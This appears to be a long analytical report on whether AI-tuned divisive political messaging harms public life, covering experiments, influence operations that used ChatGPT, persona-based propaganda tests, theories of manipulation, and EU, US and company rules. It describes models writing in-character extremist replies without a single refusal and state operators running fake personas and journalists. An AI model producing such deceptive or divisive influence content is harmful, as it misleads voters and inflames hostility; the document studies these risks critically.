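| Version | Anger | Disgust | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.93 | 2.62 | 2.84 |
| Neutral, balanced | 3.02 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 3.24 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Emotional, balanced | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Emotional, one-sided | 3.18 | 3.36 | 3.53 |

Both emotional versions caused significantly more disgust than the original, and the emotional, one-sided version also caused significantly more anxiety. The differences in anger could be due to chance. The emotional, balanced version scored 0.74 points above the original for disgust, but the neutral, balanced version also scored 0.45 points above it. More than half of the 0.74-point increase may therefore come from AI rewriting in general, or from noise.

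Ratings of bias, trustworthiness and one-sidedness barely differed between versions. When readers learned that AI had altered the article, their trust in it fell by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This fall appears in the paper's detailed results, but its abstract says that disclosure modestly improved trust.

The answers may be unreliable. The researchers discarded the written comments of 115 of the 225 participants because they were off-topic, copied, too short or apparently written by AI. Some were hotel reviews. The researchers kept the same people's numerical ratings, which is common practice, but someone who pastes in a hotel review may not have read the article carefully. They also seem to have recruited readers for one version at a time, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the text.

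More importantly, the study didn't measure hostility towards a group. Khatiwada and colleagues asked whether readers felt disgusted, but not by whom, and they didn't include a feeling thermometer for either party. They also chose the FEMA article partly because a model could make it emotional without making it too polarising. This helped them isolate the effect of tone, but it made the study a poor test of divisive messages.

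### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers have separately tested exposure to divisive posts and to emotional AI rewrites of news. No published experiment seems to have shown people either an original post or an AI version written to be more divisive, then asked how warmly they felt towards the group the post attacked.

A test with a single post would probably not detect an effect. In the experiment that added polarising posts to people's feeds, participants got about 76 extra posts over the week, and their warmth fell by 2.48 points. If each post contributed equally, one post would have lowered warmth by about 0.03 points. With a standard deviation of 20, a study would need several million readers per version to detect that change reliably. The difference between a divisive post and a milder version would presumably be smaller still. A survey right after reading might find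 a larger reaction, but it might be gone by the next day.

A more practical test would reword many posts over a week or more. An extension like Piccardi and colleagues' could show consenting participants the original posts, ordinary AI rewrites or divisive ones. The researchers could then measure warmth towards the other side, ask participants to guess how many of its members hold extreme views, and repeat both questions a month later. They would first have to solve an ethical problem, because the divisive rewrites would attribute insults to people who never wrote them. Re-ranking avoids this problem because it leaves every post as its author wrote it.

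## The argument that cheap, automated tuning harms public life

If one extra hostile post cools a reader's feelings towards the other side by about 0.03 points, a single divisive library notice hardly matters. The worry about AI is mostly about quantity, because anyone with a model can produce thousands of such notices in an afternoon. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Messages tuned for division or impulse are now very cheap to make.
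2. Campaigns, governments and private groups have reasons to make them.
3. The messages reach people.
4. They make the people they reach more hostile, or quicker to act without thinking.
5. The total harm is greater than what human-written messages already do.

The argument fails if any of its five steps is false. If the messages are cheap but nobody sees them, or if they only replace equally nasty messages written by people, public life is no worse off.

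### How cheap the messages are

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary computer could run a set of fake political commentators. Olejnik used four small models that run on consumer hardware, including one built into Google's Chrome browser. He wrote eight personas, each with an ideology, a style, a tone and an instruction such as "disagree". One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational.

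The models replied in character to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Each persona answered the original post and then the comment that the original poster had found most convincing. That makes 4 × 8 × 180 × 2 = 11,520 replies.

None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, so the true refusal rate is very probably below 0.026% (3/11,520, a standard upper bound for events that never occur in a sample). The replies also stayed in character, typically scoring 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5.

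Olejnik counted how many replies from the four far-left and far-right personas were extreme, meaning both strongly worded and openly ideological. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of replies to the original post were extreme, as were 69% to 85% of replies to counter-arguments. The requested tone also made a large difference. When answering counter-arguments, the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona gave extreme replies at least 94% of the time with every model, compared with 37% to 67% for an empathetic, analytical persona with the same ideology.

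One of the four models under test assigned all the scores, without any human raters, and Olejnik didn't measure persuasion. His figures only weakly support his conclusion that extreme views are the easiest to automate. His measure of ideological consistency gives 30% of its weight to how forceful a reply is, so a moderate persona loses points for mild replies. Even so, the ordinary left-wing persona scored higher than the average for the far-left ones.

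The study leaves little doubt that the text is cheap to produce, but text may never have been the main cost of an operation. Olejnik lists five things an automated operation needs: a capable model, well-designed personas, a memory that keeps the personas from contradicting themselves, rules for when to post, and a way onto the platforms without getting caught. He tested the first two but didn't build the rest. He thinks it can be put together from existing parts, which is plausible.

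He also suggests that the personas could be recognisable as AI because they are too consistent. Human zealots may be just as consistent, however, and the suggestion is untested because all 115,200 of the study's automated judgements concerned AI replies.

The library group needs none of this machinery. It has a real account, real neighbours and one grievance, so most of the work is writing the text, which the model does. The claim that tuning is cheap is strongest for people like them, who post under their own names.

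### Who uses AI for political messages, and for what

American campaigns use AI. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis of campaign finance records, which found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. About 30 parties and political action committees had also paid the company. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700, a trivial sum for a national party. Consultants told the Post that the records understate how many candidates use such tools.

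Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said people mostly use AI to write emails, advertising copy and scripts. In a survey of political consultants, 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. They used it mainly for internal tasks.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns text voters using chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations in a day. The chatbots ask voters what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who used one, told CBS that he is "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to.

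These reports show people using AI to draft messages, but not to make them more divisive. Nobody in them describes asking a model to make an email angrier or to blame a group, and Parsi's stated aim was close to the opposite. Such requests may still happen without being reported, since finance records list payments but not prompts, and a campaign has no reason to advertise what it asked a model to do.

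OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two covert campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian one ran a fake research institute in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, although foreign governments and their contractors might seem more likely to want division for its own sake. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced most of the institute's original content.

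The operators did use ChatGPT for some deceptive material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The episode closest to a deliberate attempt to divide people took place in Peru. By their own account, the operators posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, but OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had no part in. If they did send the email, it relied on forgery and a divisive subject, and charged wording would probably have made it less believable.

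The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes or replies.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes an earlier case in which accounts, probably from China, generated comments and images claiming that data centres raise families' electricity bills. Covertly joining an existing domestic argument may well inflame it, but many Americans sincerely make the same claim.

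### Whether rivals have to copy each other

The people in these cases wanted money, votes, conversations or favourable press, and charged wording doesn't reliably bring any of these. Voters also trust a message less when they know AI wrote it, according to studies the Post mentions. So a sceptic can accept that campaigns have good reason to use AI but doubt that they have much reason to use it to divide people.

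Competition might supply the reason. Suppose two candidates from the same party seek money from the same donors, and each raises $100,000 a month with plain emails. If one switches to alarming emails, that candidate raises $110,000 and the other drops to $95,000. If both switch, donors tire of it and each candidate raises $97,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the trap works:

| | Rival sends plain emails | Rival sends alarming emails |
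|---|---|---|
| **You send plain emails** | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| **You send alarming emails** | $110,000 | $97,000 |

Each candidate raises more money by sending alarming emails, whatever the rival does, so both send them and both end up poorer than when they started. Their readers also get twice the alarm, a harm the table does not include.

Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive, told the Post about a similar pressure, saying that people on the left were asking, "If the right is using it, why aren't we?" She compared AI to negative advertising, which voters say they dislike but politicians keep using because it works. But she was describing pressure to use AI in general, which is not the same as pressure to use it divisively.

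The more direct evidence comes from *Moloch's Bargain*, in which models trained on simulated voters' choices drifted towards populist language. Campaigns may soon use simulated voters too. *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns* (Pazzanese, 2026) describes a Harvard event where strategists from both parties said they expected pollsters to test messages on "synthetic" groups of voters. One of them, Sara Fagen, predicted that a campaign would eventually send 20 million people 20 million different messages, though probably not by 2028.

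Campaigns fall into this trap only if the alarming emails raise more money at first, or if campaigns believe they do. Campaigns also copy winners, which in the 2026 midterm elections would have meant buying fewer AI-generated advertisements. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on such advertisements for those elections, and that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly.

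### Getting anyone to read them

Much of the recent scepticism concerns attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part. The hard part, in Simon's view, is getting someone's attention and then changing a view they already hold.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the problem by building on an old distinction in political science: a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. In the first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot about university fees for illegal immigrants raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. A video of a teacher arguing the same case was as effective. However, participants in the experiment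 were paid to pay attention.

The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside an experiment. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot.

That figure limits what any improvement in persuasiveness can achieve. Even if the chatbot had won over everyone it talked to, it would have gained 73 supporters, fewer than the 83 that a weak message would have gained by persuading 1% of the people who saw it.

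Campaign texts have the same problem. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, well below the 5% to 10% that a seller of such a service quoted.

Simon also repeats an estimate from Chen and colleagues that seems to favour AI, which is that it costs about $48 to $75 to persuade a voter with a chatbot and $100 with conventional advertising. The comparison rests on lopsided assumptions. For the chatbot, the researchers assumed that the full 5-point effect would survive outside the experiment. For video advertisements, they assumed that only 1% of it would, which was the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted. At $50 per thousand views, the cost is:

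$0.05 per view / 0.0005 persuaded per view = $100 per voter

The middle guess among the experts was 14%. With that figure, and the same price per view, it becomes:

$0.05 / 0.007 ≈ $7 per voter

The researchers acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently. By the experts' middle estimate, ordinary video advertising is far cheaper than the chatbot, and a campaign can buy it by the million.

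All these figures concern conversations, which people have to agree to. Nobody has to agree to see the library notice, which simply turns up in the feed. The attention problem is therefore less severe for tuned posts, and Chen and colleagues allow that flooding social media might prove cheaper than chatbots. But a post still has to compete with everything else in the feed, and where it appears can easily matter more than how it is worded. In simplified form:

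Total movement = people shown the notice × share who read it × effect on each reader

Suppose the group's own page shows the notice to 500 residents, while the local newspaper's page would show it to 5,000. One person in five reads it in either place. The plain version moves each reader by 2 points, and the tuned version is 30% more persuasive, at 2.6 points. That is generous, since it's about the gain that Bai and colleagues found when people picked the best of five AI drafts. The totals are:

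Tuned notice, group's page: 500 × 0.2 × 2.6 = 260

Plain notice, newspaper's page: 5,000 × 0.2 × 2 = 2,000

If sharing also brings the tuned wording 44% more readers, its total rises to about 374, still less than a fifth of the other total. Without the extra sharing, the tuned wording would have to move each reader by 20 points to match the other total. This result comes from the assumed tenfold difference in audience, but differences of that size are common online.

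Wording does affect which messages a newspaper will carry. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators of the Iranian campaign produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. One of those outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. The model helped the articles spread by making them sound professional, whereas editors might have rejected angrier drafts.

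### Coordinated AI accounts

Someone without access to a newspaper could try to fake an audience. One account posts the divisive notice, and a hundred others, all run by models, like it and argue about it in the replies. If the platform's ranking software counts this as genuine interest, it shows the notice to real residents, whose reactions then keep it circulating. The fake accounts only need to get the notice in front of people, not persuade them. They could also make a fringe opinion look common.

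The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence for it. Olejnik describes Schroeder and colleagues' work on malicious "swarms" of AI accounts as a conceptual model without measurements. His own experiment did not involve accounts or a platform.

The attempts that investigators have exposed seem to have had little effect. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations, from 2024, which found that many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against limits on Nvidia's sales to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Platforms can also weaken the tactic. X has reportedly changed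 to favour friends' posts, which should already do so.

Tadepalli goes too far, though, when he treats the 2024 scores as proof that such operations are always ineffective, because state operations that use AI can evidently reach real audiences. A month before he wrote, OpenAI had rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian articles 4. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, these were the first campaigns the company considered high-impact.

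The details of those ratings give little support to the fear of AI swarms. The Iranian comments, the only part of either campaign that resembled a swarm, got a 2. OpenAI finds that, among the 30 operations it has exposed, those that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's verdict that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

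This record has a gap because OpenAI can catch only people who use its models. Olejnik argues that a careful operator would run a small model privately, where no company can watch. He may be right, and no one would report a swarm that blended in perfectly. But the lack of reports is equally consistent with there being few successful swarms.

### Looking for effects outside experiments

Tadepalli argues that even if the messages reach people, results from experiments won't carry over, because participants in experiments have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. He calls this "easy-mode persuasion". Researchers have found that AI can beat expert human persuaders in conversation, so he expected to see signs of this in the 2026 midterms, but found none.

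His main evidence is that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, even though Republicans bought most of the AI-generated advertisements. He reasons that if AI messages had changed minds, voters would have swung late towards the party that sent most of them, and the polls would have partly missed that swing.

This is evidence against a very large effect but not a modest one. If AI messages had gained Republicans one point while something else cost them five, the polls could have been wrong by the same four points. Advertisements that ran for months would also have shifted the polls along with the votes, so there would be no late swing to find. And an AI-generated advertisement may be an ordinary script with synthetic video, so the spending figure doesn't measure spending on tuned wording.

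Vote shares also do not measure hostility. Suppose tuned messages lower 5% of adults' warmth towards the other party by 2.5 points, about the effect of a week of extra polarising posts on X. The national average then falls by 0.125 points. If warmth scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 400,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Ordinary polls are far too small to detect it, although millions of people would have become a little more hostile.

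That reply is partly fair, but it weakens the argument it defends. If the effects are too small to detect, they aren't the collapse of public debate that the more alarming versions of the argument predict. And if no failure to find evidence can count against a claim, nobody has a reason to believe it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes the reasonable middle position that AI probably doesn't yet outdo professionals in the real world, and that we understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

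A campaign could answer part of the question by sending plain emails to a random tenth of its mailing list and tuned ones to everyone else, then comparing donations, turnout and warmth towards the other party in the two groups. Campaigns already run tests like this for opens and clicks, so they would only have to measure these outcomes as well.

### Added harm and replaced harm

The last step is the hardest to establish, because people were producing hostile messages in bulk long before AI. About a tenth of the posts in the X experiment's feeds were already polarising. A feed also has limited room, so AI posts may replace human ones instead of adding to them. If a resident reads 100 posts a day, 11 of them hostile, and AI accounts now write five of those 11, the resident reads as much hostility as before. The harm grows only if the number of hostile posts rises, or if the AI versions are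 worse than the ones they replace.

Where a sender has to pay for attention, cheap writing makes little difference to the bill. Showing a million people as many extra polarising posts as the X experiment did, about 76 each over the week, would take 76 million views. At the $50 per thousand views that Chen and colleagues heard from campaigns, the price would be:

76,000,000 / 1,000 × $50 = $3.8 million a week

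Google's lowest listed price, $2.70, would bring the cost down to about $205,000. These prices are for video advertisements, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, one person could write the 76 short posts in a couple of days, so using a model would save a few hundred dollars.

AI could even make public debate less hostile overall, if routine editing calms more messages than deliberate tuning inflames. Ordinary AI editing tends to remove hostility, and as far as anyone can tell, far more people ask a model to tidy up a message than to make it crueller. But an overall improvement would be little comfort to a group that a campaign has singled out.

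The argument is more convincing in places that have had little professional propaganda. A US Senate race already attracts as many hostile messages as voters can take in, and some of the best-paid writers in politics produce them. A dispute over a library's opening hours has always been too small to attract a consultant. In a small town, a model could produce messages that nobody would otherwise have written, and a residents' group could post them to an audience that already knows it and reads its posts. A few dozen posts about newcomers might then make up most of what the town reads on the subject. Researchers have studied national parties, national elections and foreign governments, so nobody knows whether this is happening in small towns.

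## When an appeal counts as manipulation, and what laws and company rules forbid

If a residents' group filled a small town's feeds with posts blaming newcomers, somebody would soon accuse it of manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what that word means. The disagreement matters in practice because the EU now bans some manipulative uses of AI, and AI companies have their own rules. This section uses three invented messages as test cases.

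- **The care-home post:** "The council knew for two years that the care home's heating was broken. Eleven people spent January in freezing rooms. It's a disgrace." The writer is angry, and every fact is accurate.
- **The deadline email:** "Donations close at MIDNIGHT. After that we can't save the library." The campaign will happily take donations tomorrow.
- **The hill post:** The residents' draft listed how all nine councillors voted on Sunday closing and where each of them lives. A model turned it into "Four of the five councillors who took our Sundays live on the hill. Remember that when the newcomers say they love this town." The count is correct, but the rewrite leaves out that three of the four councillors who voted against closing also live on the hill.

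### Deception, bypassing reason and exploiting a weakness

On the simplest account, manipulation is deception. By that definition the deadline email is manipulative, because it gives readers a false belief to get their money, and the care-home post isn't. The hill post contains no false statement, but it suggests that councillors from the hill voted differently from the rest. In fact, four of the seven hill councillors backed the closure, as did one of the other two.

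The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) describes a broader version, the trickery account, in which a manipulator tries to give people a faulty belief, an unsuitable emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. The hill post probably counts as manipulation on this account, since it invites resentment of a whole neighbourhood for what four people did and draws attention to their addresses instead of their reasons. The care-home post doesn't count as long as anger is a fitting response to people freezing in their rooms.

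Some philosophers judge whether anger is fitting by the influencer's own standards, and others by objective ones. By the influencer's standards, a resident who sincerely blames the newcomers isn't manipulating anyone, but a consultant who posts the same words while thinking the charge is nonsense is being manipulative. Readers therefore can't tell from the post alone whether it is manipulative by those standards.

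Someone who asks a model for "more clicks" may have no opinion about the newcomers but can still be manipulating readers, according to the philosopher Michael Klenk's account. Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent because they choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows people real reasons. Indirect tuning fits that description well, because a publisher who trains a model on engagement selects whatever wording gets a response.

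Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but none of the three messages. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer a looser version that defines manipulation as hidden influence. That definition fits the deadline email, which hides that the deadline is false, and the hill post, which hides what the model left out. But it leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are visible and which most people would call manipulative.

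The loosest definition of manipulation counts any non-rational influence. It also includes the care-home post and graphic warnings about smoking, which seems wrong. Its defenders can reply that suitable emotions are part of good reasoning, but then they have to say which emotions are suitable, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

A third approach is to check whether the message exploits a weakness. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The deadline email plays on the fear of missing a chance, and the hill post plays on people's readiness to think badly of outsiders. Concern for freezing pensioners is hardly a weakness. But people disagree about what counts as one, since what some call bias against outsiders, others call loyalty to neighbours.

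| Account | Care-home post | Deadline email | Hill post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (false beliefs only) | No | Yes | Only by implication |
| Trickery (faulty beliefs, emotions or attention) | No, if the anger is fitting | Yes | Probably |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Partly |
| Exploiting a weakness | No | Yes | Yes, if group loyalty is a weakness |

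In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, combine several of these ideas in a definition meant for AI text. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the quality or independence of their decisions. The definition covers AI text that a person publishes word for word, so it could apply to the hill post. But the researchers admit that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound health research and also shames clients about their bodies.

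Calling a message manipulative doesn't settle whether sending it was wrong. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something more important, such as saving lives, outweighs or cancels the objection. It is also unclear whether messages to supporters count as manipulation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. If the hill post reaches only residents who already resent the newcomers, it may not manipulate them in that sense, even if it makes them more hostile.

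The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, argues that lawmakers can work with an approximate definition if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. False deadlines are a good candidate. EU consumer law already forbids traders from rushing customers by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. That rule covers selling, so a shop would break it by emailing customers a false deadline for a sofa offer, but a political party generally wouldn't break it by putting a false deadline in a request for donations.

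### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
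4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because its fines are the highest in the Act.

The hill post might satisfy the second condition. The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities, even if nobody intends harm. It's less clear that a "system" deploys the technique when a person chooses the text and posts it.

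The third condition is harder to meet because it requires a decision. A resident who likes the newcomers a little less after reading the post hasn't decided anything. A resident who stops buying from a newcomer's bakery has made a decision, but it would be hard to show that the post appreciably impaired their ability to choose.

The post almost certainly falls outside the ban because it doesn't meet the harm condition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission recognises physical, psychological and financial harm, and judges its significance by factors such as severity, scale, duration and the victims' vulnerability. The X experiment suggests that a single hostile post barely changes how a reader feels. Hostility between groups isn't a listed harm, although a long campaign that led to a family's harassment could cause psychological harm. Cumulative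 effects count, so the ban is more likely to cover a stream of thousands of posts than a single one.

The care-home post isn't banned, because the guidelines exclude emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. The deadline email is clearly deceptive, but a lost £10 donation probably isn't significant harm. Emails that used false deadlines to drain a confused pensioner's savings would cause significant harm, and might also fall under a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation.

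The Act also treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, and the strict duties for them start in December 2027. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines include chatbots that try to win votes for a candidate, but exclude tools for "generating campaign material" on the grounds that voters aren't directly exposed to the tools' output. This reasoning is odd, because voters will read the material. If the final version keeps the exclusion, a party could use AI to mass-produce divisive leaflets without its writing tool counting as high-risk, while a chatbot that made the same case politely would count.

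### Labels for AI text

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but kept that date, as the law firm COBALT explains. The main exception is that systems already on the market got extra time to comply with the duty to mark AI output, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

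Two of the duties concern written messages. Companies that provide AI systems must put a machine-readable mark in the text their systems produce. Organisations that publish text to inform people about matters of public interest must tell readers if AI generated or altered it.

Under the European Commission's (2026) non-binding July guidelines, the marking duty doesn't cover grammar corrections or light polishing, but it does cover rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The hill post clearly goes beyond polishing, so the model's provider would have to mark it. Replacing only "close" with "rob" is a less clear case, but it arguably needs a mark too, because it presents a decision as a crime.

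The residents' group might also have to give its readers a visible label. Public interest includes local matters, and one of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. One exception is for individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It would cover a resident posting alone, but less clearly a volunteer posting for an association.

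The other exception covers text that a person has properly reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts; a quick glance or a spelling check isn't enough. The responsible person's identity and contact details should be easy to find. Any substantial AI rewriting after the review cancels the exception.

The hill post could pass such a review because its facts are correct, so a group that reviewed it could publish it without a visible label. A bland AI-written notice that nobody had checked would need one. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent errors and hidden automation, but it means readers can't tell from the label whether a post is divisive. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Article 50 requires openness about AI and doesn't restrict what people use it for.

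### Duties on platforms and advertisers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms and search engines a broader duty to assess the risks their services pose to society, including to civic discourse and elections, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. It comes closest of any EU law to dealing with division itself. A platform might have to consider whether its ranking software promotes posts that blame groups, but it wouldn't have to remove the hill post, and the residents' group would have no duty under the Act.

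The platforms mostly assess themselves. Nonea cites a civil-society review of the first round of reports, which found that companies gave few numbers, left out risks they weren't already addressing, and offered little proof that their remedies worked. The Commission can investigate a platform it doubts. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* describes the Commission's case against TikTok, which concerns the manipulation of recommendations by coordinated fake accounts and the company's rules on political advertising, not the tone of posts.

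The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and say who paid for them, and it limits the use of personal data to target people. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Feedback on the draft Commission Guidance* (2025) supports this openness as a way to help people recognise political advertisements and see where they come from. The regulation doesn't control the wording of advertisements, so the hill post and the plain version would probably both need a label if the group paid to promote them before a council election. It doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

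Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This removed one way to pay for an audience, both for people spreading divisive messages and for small groups with calm ones. It did not affect unpaid posts.

Older laws may matter more than any of these. EU countries must criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, a list that doesn't include "newcomers". A prosecutor might have a case if everyone in town knew that the word meant a particular ethnic group, but two sentences about how councillors voted would be a weak basis for a prosecution.

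### American law

More than half of US states have passed laws on AI in political messages. Most deal with deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video of people doing or saying things they never did or said. Some states require a disclaimer, and others ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election. The hill post contains only text and invents no speech or event, so these laws generally don't cover it.

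Even some deepfake laws have failed in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two from California. The first restricted deceptive AI content about elections, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The second required large platforms to remove or label such content, and it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

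A law against divisive wording would face a harder test. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who wore a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan. The Court reasoned that people choose words for their emotional force as much as for their literal meaning, and that the Constitution protects both. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court held that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. The hill post is a true statement about how elected officials voted, which is the kind of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly.

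The fundraising email with the false midnight deadline has less protection, because states can punish fraud and can use consumer law against some fundraising tricks. Several attorneys general investigated pre-ticked boxes that turned a single political donation into a recurring one. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected the argument by WinRed, the Republican donation platform, that federal election law blocked Minnesota's investigation. A false deadline is a weaker case than a hidden monthly charge, since donors who respond to it know how much they are giving, but a state could still argue that the lie got them to pay.

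Federal law could override state AI rules, a process lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so overriding one takes Congress or the courts. The outcome makes almost no difference to the hill post, which would be just as legal without any state deepfake laws.

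### What the companies forbid

AI companies can go further than governments, because the First Amendment doesn't limit a private company's terms of use. These are the relevant rules, with the date of each version:

| Company | Political persuasion | Deception and influence operations | The hill post |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (usage policies, October 2025) | Bans political campaigning and lobbying | Bans election interference, deceit, spam and impersonation | Possibly banned as lobbying |
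| Anthropic (usage policy, September 2025) | Allows most political content but restricts the targeting of voters | Bans deceptive or disruptive uses that undermine democratic processes | Probably allowed |
| Google (generative AI policy, December 2024) | No general ban | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive | Probably allowed |
| Meta (policy for its Llama 4 models, April 2025) | No general ban | Bans disinformation and fake online engagement | Probably allowed |

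OpenAI's rule is the strictest, but it depends on a message's purpose, not its tone. If asking the council to reverse its decision counts as lobbying, the polite version of the notice breaks the rule too. Some congressional candidates report paying for OpenAI subscriptions, which suggests that the ban doesn't keep campaigns from using its products. Anthropic also had a broader ban until 2025, when it narrowed the rule to allow legitimate political discussion. The narrower rule is easier to defend but leaves more room for messages like the hill post.

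All four companies also forbid harassment and hate. A post that named one newcomer and urged readers to shout at her would break those rules. A post that encouraged resentment of people from a particular street is much harder to classify, and the tests of refusals suggest that models often comply with mild requests for such posts.

Meta has an additional enforcement problem because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies of Llama. It has more control over its own platforms, where it removes networks of fake accounts coordinated to mislead people. It also said in 2023 that political advertisers couldn't use its AI tools for writing advertisements.

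### Manipulation in the companies' risk frameworks

Besides usage rules for customers, the companies publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if they find them.

In its first risk framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological and nuclear threats. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. GPT-4o narrowly reached "medium", two levels below that. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

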